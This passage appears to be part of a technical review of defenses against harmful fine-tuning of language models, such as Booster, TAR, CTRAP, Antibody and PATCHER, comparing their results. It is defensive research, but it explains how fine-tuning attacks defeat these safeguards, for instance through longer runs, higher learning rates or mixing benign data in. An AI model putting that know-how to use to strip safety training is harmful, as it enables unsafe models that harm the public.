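The noise term matters because raising the harmful loss alone gives shallow protection. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 harmful examples and rated its answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored 0.47, a model trained without the noise term scored 0.26, and RepNoise scored 0.08. The steep fall in the SFT baseline's harmful loss in Booster's tests also suggests that a high harmful loss alone gives shallow protection.

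RepNoise and T-Vaccine are quite different methods, but in both, the last third of the network contributes little to the defense. When Rosati and colleagues froze layers 20 to 31 during RepNoise's defense training, the score after the same attack was 0.10, almost as good as with every layer trained. When they froze the first ten or so layers instead, it was 0.73, worse than with no defense.

RepNoise needs paired safe and unsafe answers, and Rosati and colleagues report that it is sensitive to its settings. It also depends heavily on the attacker's data resembling the provider's. When trained on BeaverTails, it withstood attacks using BeaverTails harm types left out of the defense training, but a different set of harmful questions could break it. Huang and colleagues add in the Booster paper that harmful fine-tuning can still reshape the activations that RepNoise has scrambled.

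### Vaccine and Booster in one objective

Vaccine changes the alignment loss and Booster adds a penalty on the harmful loss, so a provider can use them together. Huang and colleagues combine them by replacing the alignment loss f(w) in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case loss. The embedding shift ε doesn't appear in the penalty, so the worst shift is the same as in Vaccine alone.

They tested the combination with only 500 refusals, a tenth of the usual number. The figures are harmful scores on SST2 with 10% harmful data, for user files of different sizes:

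| Examples in the user's file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 27.7 | 60.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 62.12 |
| Booster | 12.2 | 26.6 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 45.08 |
| Vaccine + Booster | 6.0 | 23.8 | 44.4 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 41.20 |

The combination scored lowest in all five columns, and its average accuracy was 93.39%, compared with 94.13% for Booster alone. Its average gain of 3.88 points is about as large as the difference between two supposedly identical Booster runs elsewhere in the paper. The gain is less likely to be chance because it appears in all five columns, but this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, since the five attacks on each method presumably start from the same aligned model.

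The gain from adding Vaccine, if real, is small compared with the effect of more alignment. With 1,000 user examples, the combination of Booster and Vaccine scored 23.8, while Booster alone scored 8.3 with the usual 5,000 refusals. A provider with a limited budget would do better to extend the alignment stage than to add Vaccine. Huang and colleagues' results with Lisa also suggest that a second defense helps more when it acts during the user's fine-tuning.

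### VaccineBooster

Akram and colleagues built a similar combination, VaccineBooster, and asked whether the two parts protect different things. They aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs, then attacked it by fine-tuning for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. They then gave each model ten harmful prompts, counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and used OpenAI's moderation service to score each answer from 0 to 1 (lower is safer).

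Every model refused all ten prompts before the attack. The results afterwards were:

| Method | Refusal rate | Average moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 0.329 |
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |

Akram and colleagues see a possible trade-off in which perturbing activations makes the content of answers safer, while Booster's penalty preserves explicit refusals. The two measures can differ because a model may give a vague, harmless answer without refusing. But the experiment is much too small to establish the trade-off, as they acknowledge.

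The difference between 20% and 50% is three answers out of ten. A standard significance test gives p = 0.35, so a gap at least this large would be common if the methods were equally good. In a second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings, the gap to Booster shrank to one answer. The average moderation scores are also sensitive to single answers. If one answer moves from 0.90 to 0.04, the average falls by 0.086, which is the whole difference between VaccineBooster and Booster alone. Apart from the repeated VaccineBooster configuration, Akram and colleagues ran each setting once, without fixing the random seed, so both the training and the sampled answers could have come out differently.

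The settings are also a problem. The penalty weight was so small that the model labeled "Booster alone" was probably close to one with ordinary alignment, so its 50% refusal rate may be weak evidence about Booster. The shifts were large. VaccineBooster scales the shift in each layer to length ρ separately, whereas Vaccine limits the combined length across all layers. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, VaccineBooster's combined length is 2 × √32, or about 11.3, which is more than the largest value in Vaccine's own tests.

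Varying the strengths partly supported the proposed division of labor. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily. But raising λ to 0.1 also lowered the score, to 0.283, without increasing refusals, which is the opposite of what the penalty is supposed to do in this account.

The study shows that a provider can fit both methods into one training step, and that training on purely harmful data removed at least half the refusals in all three defended models. It can't rank the three. Akram and colleagues estimate that distinguishing refusal rates of 20% and 50% would take roughly forty prompts per method, and distinguishing 40% and 50% would take several hundred. The study also can't show that any of the three beats ordinary alignment, because it had no undefended model for comparison, and it didn't measure accuracy on a user's task.

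## Other defenses that simulate an attack during alignment

Booster is one of several defenses that simulate harmful training and then adjust the model according to what the simulation does to it. Zloczower and colleagues write the objective these defenses share as

f(w) + λ · R(w′)

Here w′ denotes the weights after the simulated attack, and R is a penalty computed at w′. Booster fits this template a little loosely, since its penalty also uses the harmful loss at w. The defenses differ in how they simulate the attack and in what R penalizes.

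Zloczower and colleagues divide defenses that simulate an attack during alignment by their intended result. "Anchoring" defenses are meant to keep an attacked model from becoming harmful. "Self-destruction" defenses let it become harmful but are meant to make it useless for anything else.

| Defense | Simulated attack | What training aims for at w′ |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Several steps | High harmful loss |
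| TAR | Many steps, at several learning rates | High entropy on hazardous text, or a preference for refusals |
| Booster | One step of fixed length | A harmful loss only slightly lower than at w |
| CTRAP | One ordinary gradient step | A model that answers everything with "error" |
| Antibody | One step of fixed length | The same as Booster, plus likely refusals |
| PATCHER | 300 steps, reused for 1,000 updates | Likely refusals |

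### MLAC and TAR

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) introduced the oldest of these methods, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). The paper poses the problem of "task blocking", or releasing a model that people can adapt to good uses but not to a particular bad one. MLAC simulates the attacker's fine-tuning and rewards a high attacker's loss during it, so R(w′) = −h(w′) in the notation used here. The paper tests MLAC on a language model that an attacker tries to fine-tune to extract demographic information from text. Despite the paper's title, Zloczower and colleagues classify MLAC as an anchoring defense.

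Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed this idea into TAR (tampering attack resistance), which they designed for attackers who hold the weights and can afford, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Each update then has five steps:

1. Sample a few attacks from a set with different settings, and run each of them from the current weights w.
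2. Compute the penalty R at the attacked weights w′, and its gradient there.
3. Go back to w and compute the gradient of a "retain loss" on harmless text.
4. Add the two gradients, each with its own weight.
5. Update w with the sum.

The retain loss replaces the alignment loss f(w). It combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations before this training. This preserves general ability but doesn't itself train the model to refuse.

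In step 4, TAR applies a gradient computed at w′ directly to w. This treats the displacement from w to w′ as a constant, although it depends on w. Booster's algorithm makes a similar approximation, but for a single step instead of a whole attack.

TAR's simulation is much larger than Booster's. Its recipe for protecting refusals trains three simulated attackers for 64 steps each, at learning rates of 2e-6, 2e-5 and 4e-5, and computes the penalty's gradient every four steps.

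Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of R matters a lot. MLAC's penalty, which maximizes cross-entropy, could make training diverge. Even when they capped the loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered.

One possible reason is that a very high loss at a few points can make up for a low loss elsewhere. Losses of 100, 100, 2 and 2 at four points along an attack average 51, which is higher than a steady loss of 10. A cap limits this effect but doesn't prevent it unless the cap is low.

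When restricting dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore rewards entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability, and with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that maximum is about 10.4. Because no point on the attack's path can exceed this maximum, a high average requires high entropy at nearly every point. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison over 750 TAR updates, rewarding entropy eventually impeded the simulated attacker along its entire path.

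A model that outputs random tokens doesn't refuse, so TAR uses a different penalty when the aim is to protect refusals. It uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The loss is −log σ(β·m), where σ is the logistic function (its values lie between 0 and 1), β is a constant, and m measures how much more the model favors the refusal over the compliant answer than a reference model does. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 50. It can't fall below zero, so raising m further barely reduces it.

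### Why Booster penalizes a difference

Huang and colleagues compare Booster with a simplified, one-step version of TAR:

f̃(w) − λ · h(w − α·∇h(w))

The symbol f̃ stands for the retain loss. TAR needs harmless text, whereas Booster needs refusals. TAR also aims for a high harmful loss after the simulated attack, whereas Booster aims for only a small reduction in that loss.

The simplified formula uses the same loss h for the attacker and the defender, but TAR uses two different losses, which Tamirisa and colleagues present as one of its innovations. The simulated attacker lowers cross-entropy, while the defender optimizes entropy or the DPO loss. With cross-entropy in both places, the formula describes MLAC's objective better than TAR's.

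In Huang and colleagues' failed experiment, the model ended up repeating a single word. They had used negative cross-entropy as the penalty, which Tamirisa and colleagues had also found unstable. The failure is therefore evidence against rewarding an unlimited loss, but not against TAR.

A single token shows why Booster's difference is steadier. Let z be the model's preference against the correct harmful token, measured in logits, so that the loss on that token is ln(1 + eᶻ). For large z, this is almost exactly z. The table compares the two penalties when the simulated attack lowers z by 0.1 (the example comes from none of the papers):

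| z | Loss before the step | Loss after the step | MLAC-style penalty, −h(w′) | Booster's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.644 | −0.644 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 5.007 | 4.907 | −4.907 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 50.000 | 49.900 | −49.900 | 0.100 |

Raising z from 5 to 50 improves the MLAC-style penalty by 45, and raising it to 500 would improve it by another 450, so the incentive to raise z never weakens. Booster's penalty hardly changes beyond z = 5, because the loss is almost linear there and the gradients before and after the step cancel.

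Booster's penalty also has a lower bound if the curvature of the harmful loss is limited. If the curvature never exceeds M, the Taylor expansion implies that the penalty can't fall below −½Mα², which is −0.05 when α = 0.1 and M = 10. Limited curvature doesn't give −h(w′) a lower bound, because a harmful loss that rises in a straight line has no curvature but can increase forever. But Booster's objective doesn't keep the curvature small, so the penalty's lower bound can drop during training.

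Because Booster's penalty is a difference, it can reward compliance. The penalty is lowest in the top row of the table (z = 0), where the model gives the harmful token a probability of 50%. TAR's penalties avoid this drawback because they depend on how the attacked model behaves, not on how much the attack changed it.

### CTRAP: making the attacked model useless

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) motivate *CTRAP* by showing a weakness in defenses that try to remove harmful knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples after applying one of two such defenses, RepNoise or negative preference optimization (NPO, which trains a model away from harmful answers). Both defenses kept the harmful score down at first, but after about 400 steps the harmful losses had fallen to around the level of an undefended model.

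Yi and colleagues blame the model's general ability to learn. Even if a defense removes the harmful knowledge, a capable model can pick it up again from the attacker's examples. They therefore try to make harmful training destroy that general ability. The objective of CTRAP (short for "collapse trap") is

f(w) + λ · c(w − α·∇h(w))

where c is the "collapse loss". To compute it, the algorithm goes through ordinary conversations and averages the negative log-probability that the model gives to one fixed token, such as "error", at every position. A low collapse loss means that the model says "error" whatever the context. Each update requires the algorithm to:

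1. compute the harmful gradient at w;
2. take one simulated step against it, to w′;
3. compute the collapse loss at w′ on ordinary conversations;
4. update w to lower both this loss and the alignment loss.

The default settings are α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The alignment data contains 5,000 helpful conversations as well as 5,000 refusals, so that the released model stays useful and doesn't refuse everything. The helpful conversations also supply the text for the collapse loss.

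CTRAP's objective has almost the opposite effect on the harmful gradient from Booster's. When α is small, the collapse loss after the step is about

c(w) − α · (∇c(w) · ∇h(w))

The first part pushes the model toward saying "error" immediately, and the alignment loss has to counteract that. The second part rewards a large overlap between the two gradients, so a step toward compliance also trains the model to say "error". CTRAP doesn't normalize its step, so a larger harmful gradient increases this overlap and makes the trap stronger. CTRAP is designed to make a harmful step cause a large change, which is the opposite of Booster's goal.

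The evidence that the trap works as designed is confusing. Yi and colleagues tracked losses on test data during later fine-tuning and report that the collapse loss rose sharply on purely harmful data, rose more slowly on mixed data and stayed low on benign data. They interpret the rise as the trap activating. But by their definition, the collapse loss should start high and fall as the trap takes effect, because a working model almost never outputs "error" in ordinary conversation. The plots may instead show the ordinary prediction loss on conversations, which would rise as the model breaks down. In that case, they do support the method.

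A collapsed model is also hard to score. The moderation model that Yi and colleagues use evaluates the prompt and answer together, and it sometimes counts an answer as safe only if the answer explicitly refuses, so a meaningless answer to a harmful prompt can count as harmful. To correct for this, they also report a harmful score based on the answer alone.

The trap is awkward for a commercial provider because many harmful uploads are accidental, as with the customer whose romantic chatbot data includes one bad piece of advice. Booster would try to give this customer a model that works and still refuses, while CTRAP is designed to damage the model, although the damage should be slight if there are only a few harmful examples. CTRAP makes more sense against deliberate attackers, but they could mix ordinary conversations into their data to preserve the model's general ability.

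### Antibody: an adaptive penalty and refusals at the attacked weights

Antibody's alignment stage uses nearly the same penalty as Booster, but it adjusts the penalty's weight λ at each update, while Booster keeps λ constant. Nguyen and colleagues derive the rule for λ from a theorem.

Let a be the gradient of the alignment loss and s the gradient of the penalty. For each update, they look for the direction δ that is closest to a while still making a required amount of progress, t, on the penalty:

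minimize ½‖a − δ‖², subject to s · δ ≥ t

The solution is

δ = a + λs, with λ = max(0, (t − s · a)/‖s‖²)

If the alignment gradient a already makes enough progress on the penalty, it is the closest allowed direction, and λ = 0. Otherwise, the smallest change that meets the requirement is to add a multiple of s, and the formula gives the amount needed. Nguyen and colleagues set t to 5‖s‖², the progress that Booster's default λ = 5 would make if the two gradients were at right angles.

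An example with two weights shows the difference. Let a = (1, 0), and compare a penalty gradient that partly agrees with it to one that partly conflicts with it:

| | Agreement, s = (0.1, 0.1) | Conflict, s = (−0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Required progress, 5‖s‖² | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antibody's λ | 0 | 10 |
| Antibody's direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Antibody's progress on the penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Booster's direction, λ = 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
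| Booster's progress on the penalty | 0.2 | 0 |

When the gradients conflict in this example, Booster makes no progress on the penalty, while Antibody doubles λ and makes the required progress. But Antibody's direction is then perpendicular to a, so it makes no progress on the alignment loss. Nguyen and colleagues say they want both losses to fall, but the theorem guarantees progress only on the penalty. Prioritizing the penalty is somewhat risky, because a model can also lower it by becoming more compliant.

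Antibody guards against this with a second term, which trains refusals at the attacked weights. It takes the same simulated harmful step, pairs the harmful prompts with generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and computes the loss on these refusals at w′. It then updates w using the gradient from w′, scaled by 0.05. A model that had become compliant would have a high loss on these refusals.

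The refusals also serve Antibody's defense during fine-tuning, which reweights the user's examples. For each example with prompt x and answer y, the provider computes the score

r = log[ P(y given x) / P(refusal given x) ]

and gives the example a weight proportional to eʳ within its batch. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a compliant answer to a harmful prompt, so harmful examples should get low scores. If a batch contains two benign examples with scores of 2 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −3, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning would give each of them a third.

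Training on harmful data can gradually make refusals less likely, which would give the harmful examples more weight and speed up the damage. Training the model to refuse at its weights after a simulated attack is meant to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues also checked the scores on a different kind of harmful data, the 100 explicitly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' attack. The harmful examples still scored lower than the benign ones before fine-tuning, and the gap widened afterwards.

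Because the weights in each batch add up to 1, the reweighting cannot reduce the total weight on harmful examples when every example in the batch is harmful. It also works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Llama-2-7B, with GSM8K as the user's task and 20% harmful data. The last row gives Booster's result in the same setting:

| Defense | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
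|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Penalty with adaptive λ | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Penalty and reweighting | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| Penalty, reweighting and refusals at w′ (full Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27 |

The penalty with adaptive λ did worse than Booster, which uses nearly the same penalty with a constant λ. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment by the same researchers, in which replacing Booster's constant λ with the adaptive one reportedly lowered the harmful score consistently. The two adaptive configurations should be almost the same model, and their GSM8K accuracies are 16.00% and 15.97%. An unreported difference in settings may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the case for the adaptive weight is weak.

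The adaptive weight also matters little in the full method. Antibody scores 1.48 on SST2, 1.24 on AGNEWS and 1.24 on GSM8K with the adaptive weight, and 1.91, 1.62 and 2.15 with a constant λ. Most of Antibody's advantage over Booster must therefore come from the reweighting and the refusals at w′.

The refusal term does less without the reweighting. Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster and varied the size of the user's file, still with 20% harmful data:

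| Examples in the user's file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.62 | 9.06 | 31.76 | 39.49 | 44.49 |
| Booster + refusals at w′ | 1.71 | 5.34 | 28.90 | 41.82 | 48.45 |

The term helps with 1,000 or 1,500 examples and slightly hurts with 2,000 or more. One explanation is that it preserves refusals through only a single short step of fine-tuning, and larger files move the model much further. Nguyen and colleagues reply that they never intended the term to work alone.

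Across the four standard tasks, full Antibody averages a harmful score of 7.04, less than half of Lisa's average. Most of that comes from AlpacaEval, where Antibody scores 24.18, better than Booster but worse than Lisa's 11.44. Antibody also needs less alignment data. With only 1,000 refusals and 1,000 harmful examples, it averages 6.39 on the three tasks other than AlpacaEval, about a sixth of Booster's score with the same data.

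A fairer comparison is with Booster combined with Lisa, since that combination also acts during fine-tuning. Averaged over SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, Antibody's harmful score is about half a point lower on Llama-2-7B and one point lower on Qwen2-7B. On Gemma2-9B it is two points higher, because of a score of 11.30 on SST2. These differences are small, so a provider could get most of Antibody's protection by combining the two existing methods. On Llama-2-7B, Antibody's average accuracy is higher, at 65.2% against 62.6%.

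### PATCHER: long attacks, reused

Booster, CTRAP and Antibody simulate one step, though a real attack may take thousands. PATCHER simulates long attacks, but only occasionally, and reuses each result. With its default settings, each round works as follows:

1. Copy the model and train every weight of the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the "attack vector".
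3. Update the original model 1,000 times to lower γ · f(w + δ) + (1 − γ) · f(w), with the same δ throughout.
4. Discard δ and start the next round.

PATCHER uses 15 rounds and a mixing weight γ (α in the paper) of 0.5, so refusing after the attack counts as much as refusing before it. Like Antibody's refusal term, PATCHER trains refusals at the attacked weights, and it uses harmful answers only to find δ.

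The attack vector can be much longer than Booster's simulated step. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best α for Booster was 0.02, while 300 AdamW steps could in principle cover a distance of about 116. The real distance is surely much shorter, because the steps don't all point the same way.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* justifies the longer simulation with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. Ideally, the defender would follow the exact gradient of the refusal loss after the real attack, which takes T_real steps. Instead, it uses the gradient at the point that a simulated attack reaches after T_sim steps. If T_sim is no larger than T_real, the relative error is at most

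η · [ M_h · T_real + M_f · G · (T_real − T_sim) ] + terms of order η²

Here η is the learning rate, and M_h and M_f are the largest curvatures of the harmful loss and the refusal loss along the way. G is a constant such that the harmful gradient is at most G times as long as the refusal gradient between the two stopping points.

The part with M_h comes from treating the attack's displacement as a constant, as TAR also does. It grows with the length of the real attack, and a longer simulation doesn't reduce it. The part with M_f comes from the mismatch in step counts and disappears when the counts match. Each missing step moves the weights further from where the defender measured its gradient, and the curvature limits how much the gradient can change over that distance.

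The experiments agree with the direction of this prediction. When the simulated attack had only 50 steps, PATCHER didn't provide a robust defense. Its protection improved quickly as the step count rose to 300, then leveled off. The paper suggests that beyond this point, the difference between the provider's harmful data and the attacker's matters more than the number of steps.

But the bound falls far too little to explain the size of the improvement. The standard test attack has 2,000 steps, so going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the mismatch from 1,950 to 1,700 steps, or by 13%. To first order in η, the bound therefore falls by at most 13%, whatever the curvatures are. More likely, 50 steps don't take the model far enough for the defender to see what a successful attack looks like.

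The bound also gets looser as the defense succeeds. If the attacked model still refuses reliably, the refusal gradient at w′ is small while the harmful gradient may remain large, so G has to be large. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and identical harmful data for the simulated and real attacks, but the experiments use AdamW and separate data. For these reasons, the result is better read as an intuition than as a guarantee.

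A similar bound covers reuse. If the simulated and real attacks both take T steps and the defender has made k updates since computing the attack vector, the relative error is at most

B + η² · M_h · M_f · T · k + terms of order η³

where B is roughly η · M_h · T and doesn't depend on k. Reuse therefore increases the bound by a fraction of about η · M_f · k. If M_f is 10 and η is 0.00001, that fraction is 2% after 200 updates and 10% after 1,000.

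The measured effect of reuse is larger. The table gives attack success rates, which are the percentages of answers that an AI judge gives the worst possible grade, on three sets of harmful prompts:

| Updates per attack vector | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 (default) | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Going from 200 to 500 updates changes little, as the bound suggests. Going to 1,000, the setting behind PATCHER's main results, clearly weakens the defense. Halving the reuse to 500 updates would increase the number of passes through the model by only 13%, from 34,500 to 39,000, if the total number of defensive updates stayed at 15,000.

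Raising the mixing weight γ from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowers the attack success rate, and accuracy on the user's task stays stable over a wide range. At γ = 1, however, training becomes unstable and the model may give incoherent answers. The objective then contains only f(w + δ), so training no longer requires the model to work without the attack vector δ. When γ is above 0.5, the refusal loss becomes much lower with the vector than without it, which means the model has adapted to perturbed weights that will not be deployed.

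PATCHER's success also depends on whether a defense against one attack vector works against the next, which it seems to. Over successive rounds, the refusal loss rises more and more slowly during the simulated attacks, even though each attack draws new random batches of harmful examples. The harmful loss also stays high during these attacks, above that of an SFT model, although PATCHER trains only refusals and no term in its objective rewards a high harmful loss. Booster acts directly on the harmful loss but leaves it low.

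## More fine-tuning steps and higher learning rates in a provider's service

Booster's penalty concerns a single short step from the aligned weights, but a customer's fine-tuning run can end much further away. Each weight can move at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, which is 0.02 in the standard attack. A customer can raise this limit without access to the weights by uploading more examples, asking for more epochs or choosing a higher learning-rate multiplier.

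### Why the protection should weaken

The argument in this part comes from none of the papers, except where it names one. Suppose the penalty halves the harmful gradient, g. How much this slows an attack depends on the optimizer:

Plain gradient descent: fall in harmful loss per step ≈ η · ‖g‖²

Adam, with steady gradients: fall in harmful loss per step ≈ η · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Under plain gradient descent, halving the gradient halves both the slope of the loss and the length of each step, so the loss falls a quarter as fast. Adam, the method behind AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. If the gradients are steady, each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step regardless of its slope, so halving the gradient only halves how fast the loss falls. A defense that halves the gradient would therefore make an attack take four times as long under plain gradient descent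 but only twice as long under Adam.

Even this delay lasts only while the gradient stays small. If the curvature of the harmful loss is at most M, the gradient's norm can grow by up to M for each unit of distance the weights move. A smaller initial gradient therefore provides a fixed delay, which a long enough run may outlast. Nguyen and colleagues note that even small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates.

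*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats defenses that resist training as ways of controlling the convergence rate, which is how quickly training reaches a low loss. Booster fits this description well, because it makes compliance slower to learn but its objective doesn't prevent training from reaching a low harmful loss.

### How benign examples help

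Most examples in a customer's batches are benign, which should make the penalty more effective. Adam sets its scale from the whole gradient, so large benign gradients keep it from enlarging small harmful ones.

One weight is enough to show this. Let the benign gradient fluctuate around zero with a typical size of b, and let the harmful gradient have a steady value of q. Adam's momentum averages out the fluctuations, but they still count toward the size it divides by. Its average step is then about η · q/√(b² + q²), and the harmful loss falls by q times that. The table gives the fall per step in units of η:

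| Size of benign gradient, b | Undefended model, q = 0.2 | Defended model, q = 0.1 | Defended as share of undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.071 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 50% |

While the benign gradients are large, halving the harmful gradient cuts the speed of harmful learning to a quarter, as in plain gradient descent. As the model learns the customer's task, the benign gradients shrink and Adam scales up the remaining gradients. From the top row to the bottom row, harmful learning becomes five times faster in the undefended model and ten times faster in the defended one. The defense should therefore work best early in a run.

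The change of scale is gradual because AdamW, with its usual setting, which *Beyond Average Safety* lists, averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. A run of 1,000 steps may end before the harmful gradients are fully scaled up, but a run of 5,000 probably won't.

### Larger uploads

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the user's file and kept the other settings of the standard attack, so a larger file means more steps. These are the harmful scores with SST2 as the user's task:

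| Examples in the user's file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful examples | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| SFT baseline | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

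Booster has the lowest harmful score in every column, but at 2,500 examples the model trained with it gives unsafe answers to half the test prompts. Its harmful score is 75% lower than the SFT baseline's at 1,000 examples and 32% lower at 2,500. Part of this shrinking advantage is a ceiling effect, since the baseline's score hardly rises after 2,000 examples while Booster's still has room to rise.

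Comparing how many steps each model takes to reach the same score avoids the ceiling. Booster scores 33.6 after 4,000 steps and the SFT baseline scores 33.7 after 2,000, so Booster makes the attack take about twice as many steps on this task.

Huang and colleagues found that Booster's harmful score hardly rose during the 2,000 steps of the standard attack. Its score of 20.1 after 3,000 steps suggests that the protection begins to fail soon after step 2,000, so the standard attack makes Booster look better than a longer one would.

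The pattern on GSM8K is similar. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the fine-tuning accuracy:

| Examples in the user's file | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 10.6 / 12.4 | 23.2 / 16.1 | 41.6 / 19.0 | 58.6 / 19.3 |
| Lisa | 4.4 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 11.8 | 9.1 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 16.1 |
| Booster | 3.6 / 13.7 | 9.5 / 18.1 | 18.1 / 19.0 | 38.5 / 21.3 |
| Booster + Lisa | 1.4 / 9.7 | 2.0 / 13.6 | 2.1 / 15.4 | 2.0 / 16.1 |

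Booster's harmful score more than doubles between 1,500 and 2,000 examples. Booster reaches 38.5 after 4,000 steps. By interpolation, the SFT baseline would reach the same score after about 2,800 steps, so the delay is shorter here than on SST2.

Lisa, which keeps the weights close to their previous values, levels off at about 10 on GSM8K. This fits the argument from distance. On SST2, however, Lisa rises to 51.5, about the same as Booster, so keeping the weights close isn't always enough.

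The two tasks also give a rough test of the idea that benign gradients hold back the harmful ones, and the results are mixed. SST2 is easy, so its gradients should shrink sooner and the attack should do more damage there. With 2,000 examples, the SFT baseline scores higher on SST2 (74.0) than on GSM8K (58.6), as expected, but Booster scores lower on SST2 (33.6) than on GSM8K (38.5).

Going from 500 to 2,500 examples multiplies the number of steps by five, but it also raises the number of different harmful examples from 50 to 250, so neither table can show whether the extra steps or the extra data causes the damage.

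### More epochs on the same data

Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of steps without changing the data by training for more epochs on a fixed file. In their default setup, 200 of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the rest come from GSM8K. Ten epochs take about 630 steps, and 100 take about 6,300.

As the number of epochs rose from 10 to 100, Booster's harmful score increased significantly, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Training used the same 200 harmful examples throughout, so an attacker can weaken Booster's protection just by training longer, without collecting more harmful text. The comparison covers only Booster and Antibody, so it doesn't show how much of Booster's advantage over ordinary alignment remains at 100 epochs.

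### Higher learning rates

In a companion test, Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate instead. Booster's harmful score rose rapidly, while Antibody's began to rise significantly only at 0.0001, ten times the standard rate. Nguyen and colleagues list this weakness among their method's limitations. Antibody's reweighting depends on refusals, and a few large steps could make refusals unlikely before the reweighting has much effect.

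The most detailed figures for Booster at a higher rate come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, which introduces a defense that repairs the model after fine-tuning. They used the usual test bed but fine-tuned at 0.00002, twice the standard rate. The table sets their harmful scores on GSM8K beside those from the Booster paper:

| Harmful share | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
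| SFT baseline, standard rate | 14.8 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Booster, standard rate | 7.7 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| SFT baseline, doubled rate | 27.5 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 |
| Booster, doubled rate | 21.0 | 42.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |

At the doubled learning rate, Booster is slightly better than ordinary alignment (SFT) when little of the data is harmful and slightly worse when more of it is. Averaged over six harmful shares from 0% to 25%, Booster scores 45.1 and SFT 45.2, where lower is better. Vaccine, an older method, did better than both on this task, averaging 34.1.

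The advantage mostly disappears on the other tasks too. With 10% harmful data, Booster has a harmful score of 49.5 on SST2, compared with 55.5 for SFT, and 46.5 on AGNEWS, compared with 54.3. At the standard learning rate, it removes about three quarters of the harmful score on both tasks. Among the models tested on GSM8K, Gemma2-9B is the exception, as Booster still lowers its harmful score from 37.8 to 26.4. On Qwen2-7B, the harmful score is 13.5 with Booster and 12.5 with SFT.

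Wang and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval for 20 epochs instead of the 100 in the Booster paper. The SFT baseline scored 23.1, compared with 40.7 in the longer run, even with the doubled learning rate. The long run probably accounts for much of the damage on that task. Booster still wasn't useful in the shorter run, where it scored 21.9, only 1.2 points below the baseline.

The learning rate may not explain Booster's whole collapse, because alignment also used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 5,000, and the attacker's examples followed a different distribution from the provider's. The smaller number probably matters little, since Booster did well with 50 in its own tests, but the change in distribution could matter a lot to a defense trained against sample attacks. That change can't explain why the SFT baseline's scores also rose so much, because ordinary alignment uses no harmful answers.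 Careless use of Booster is less likely than usual to be the cause, because its lead author, Tiansheng Huang, also co-wrote *Panacea*.

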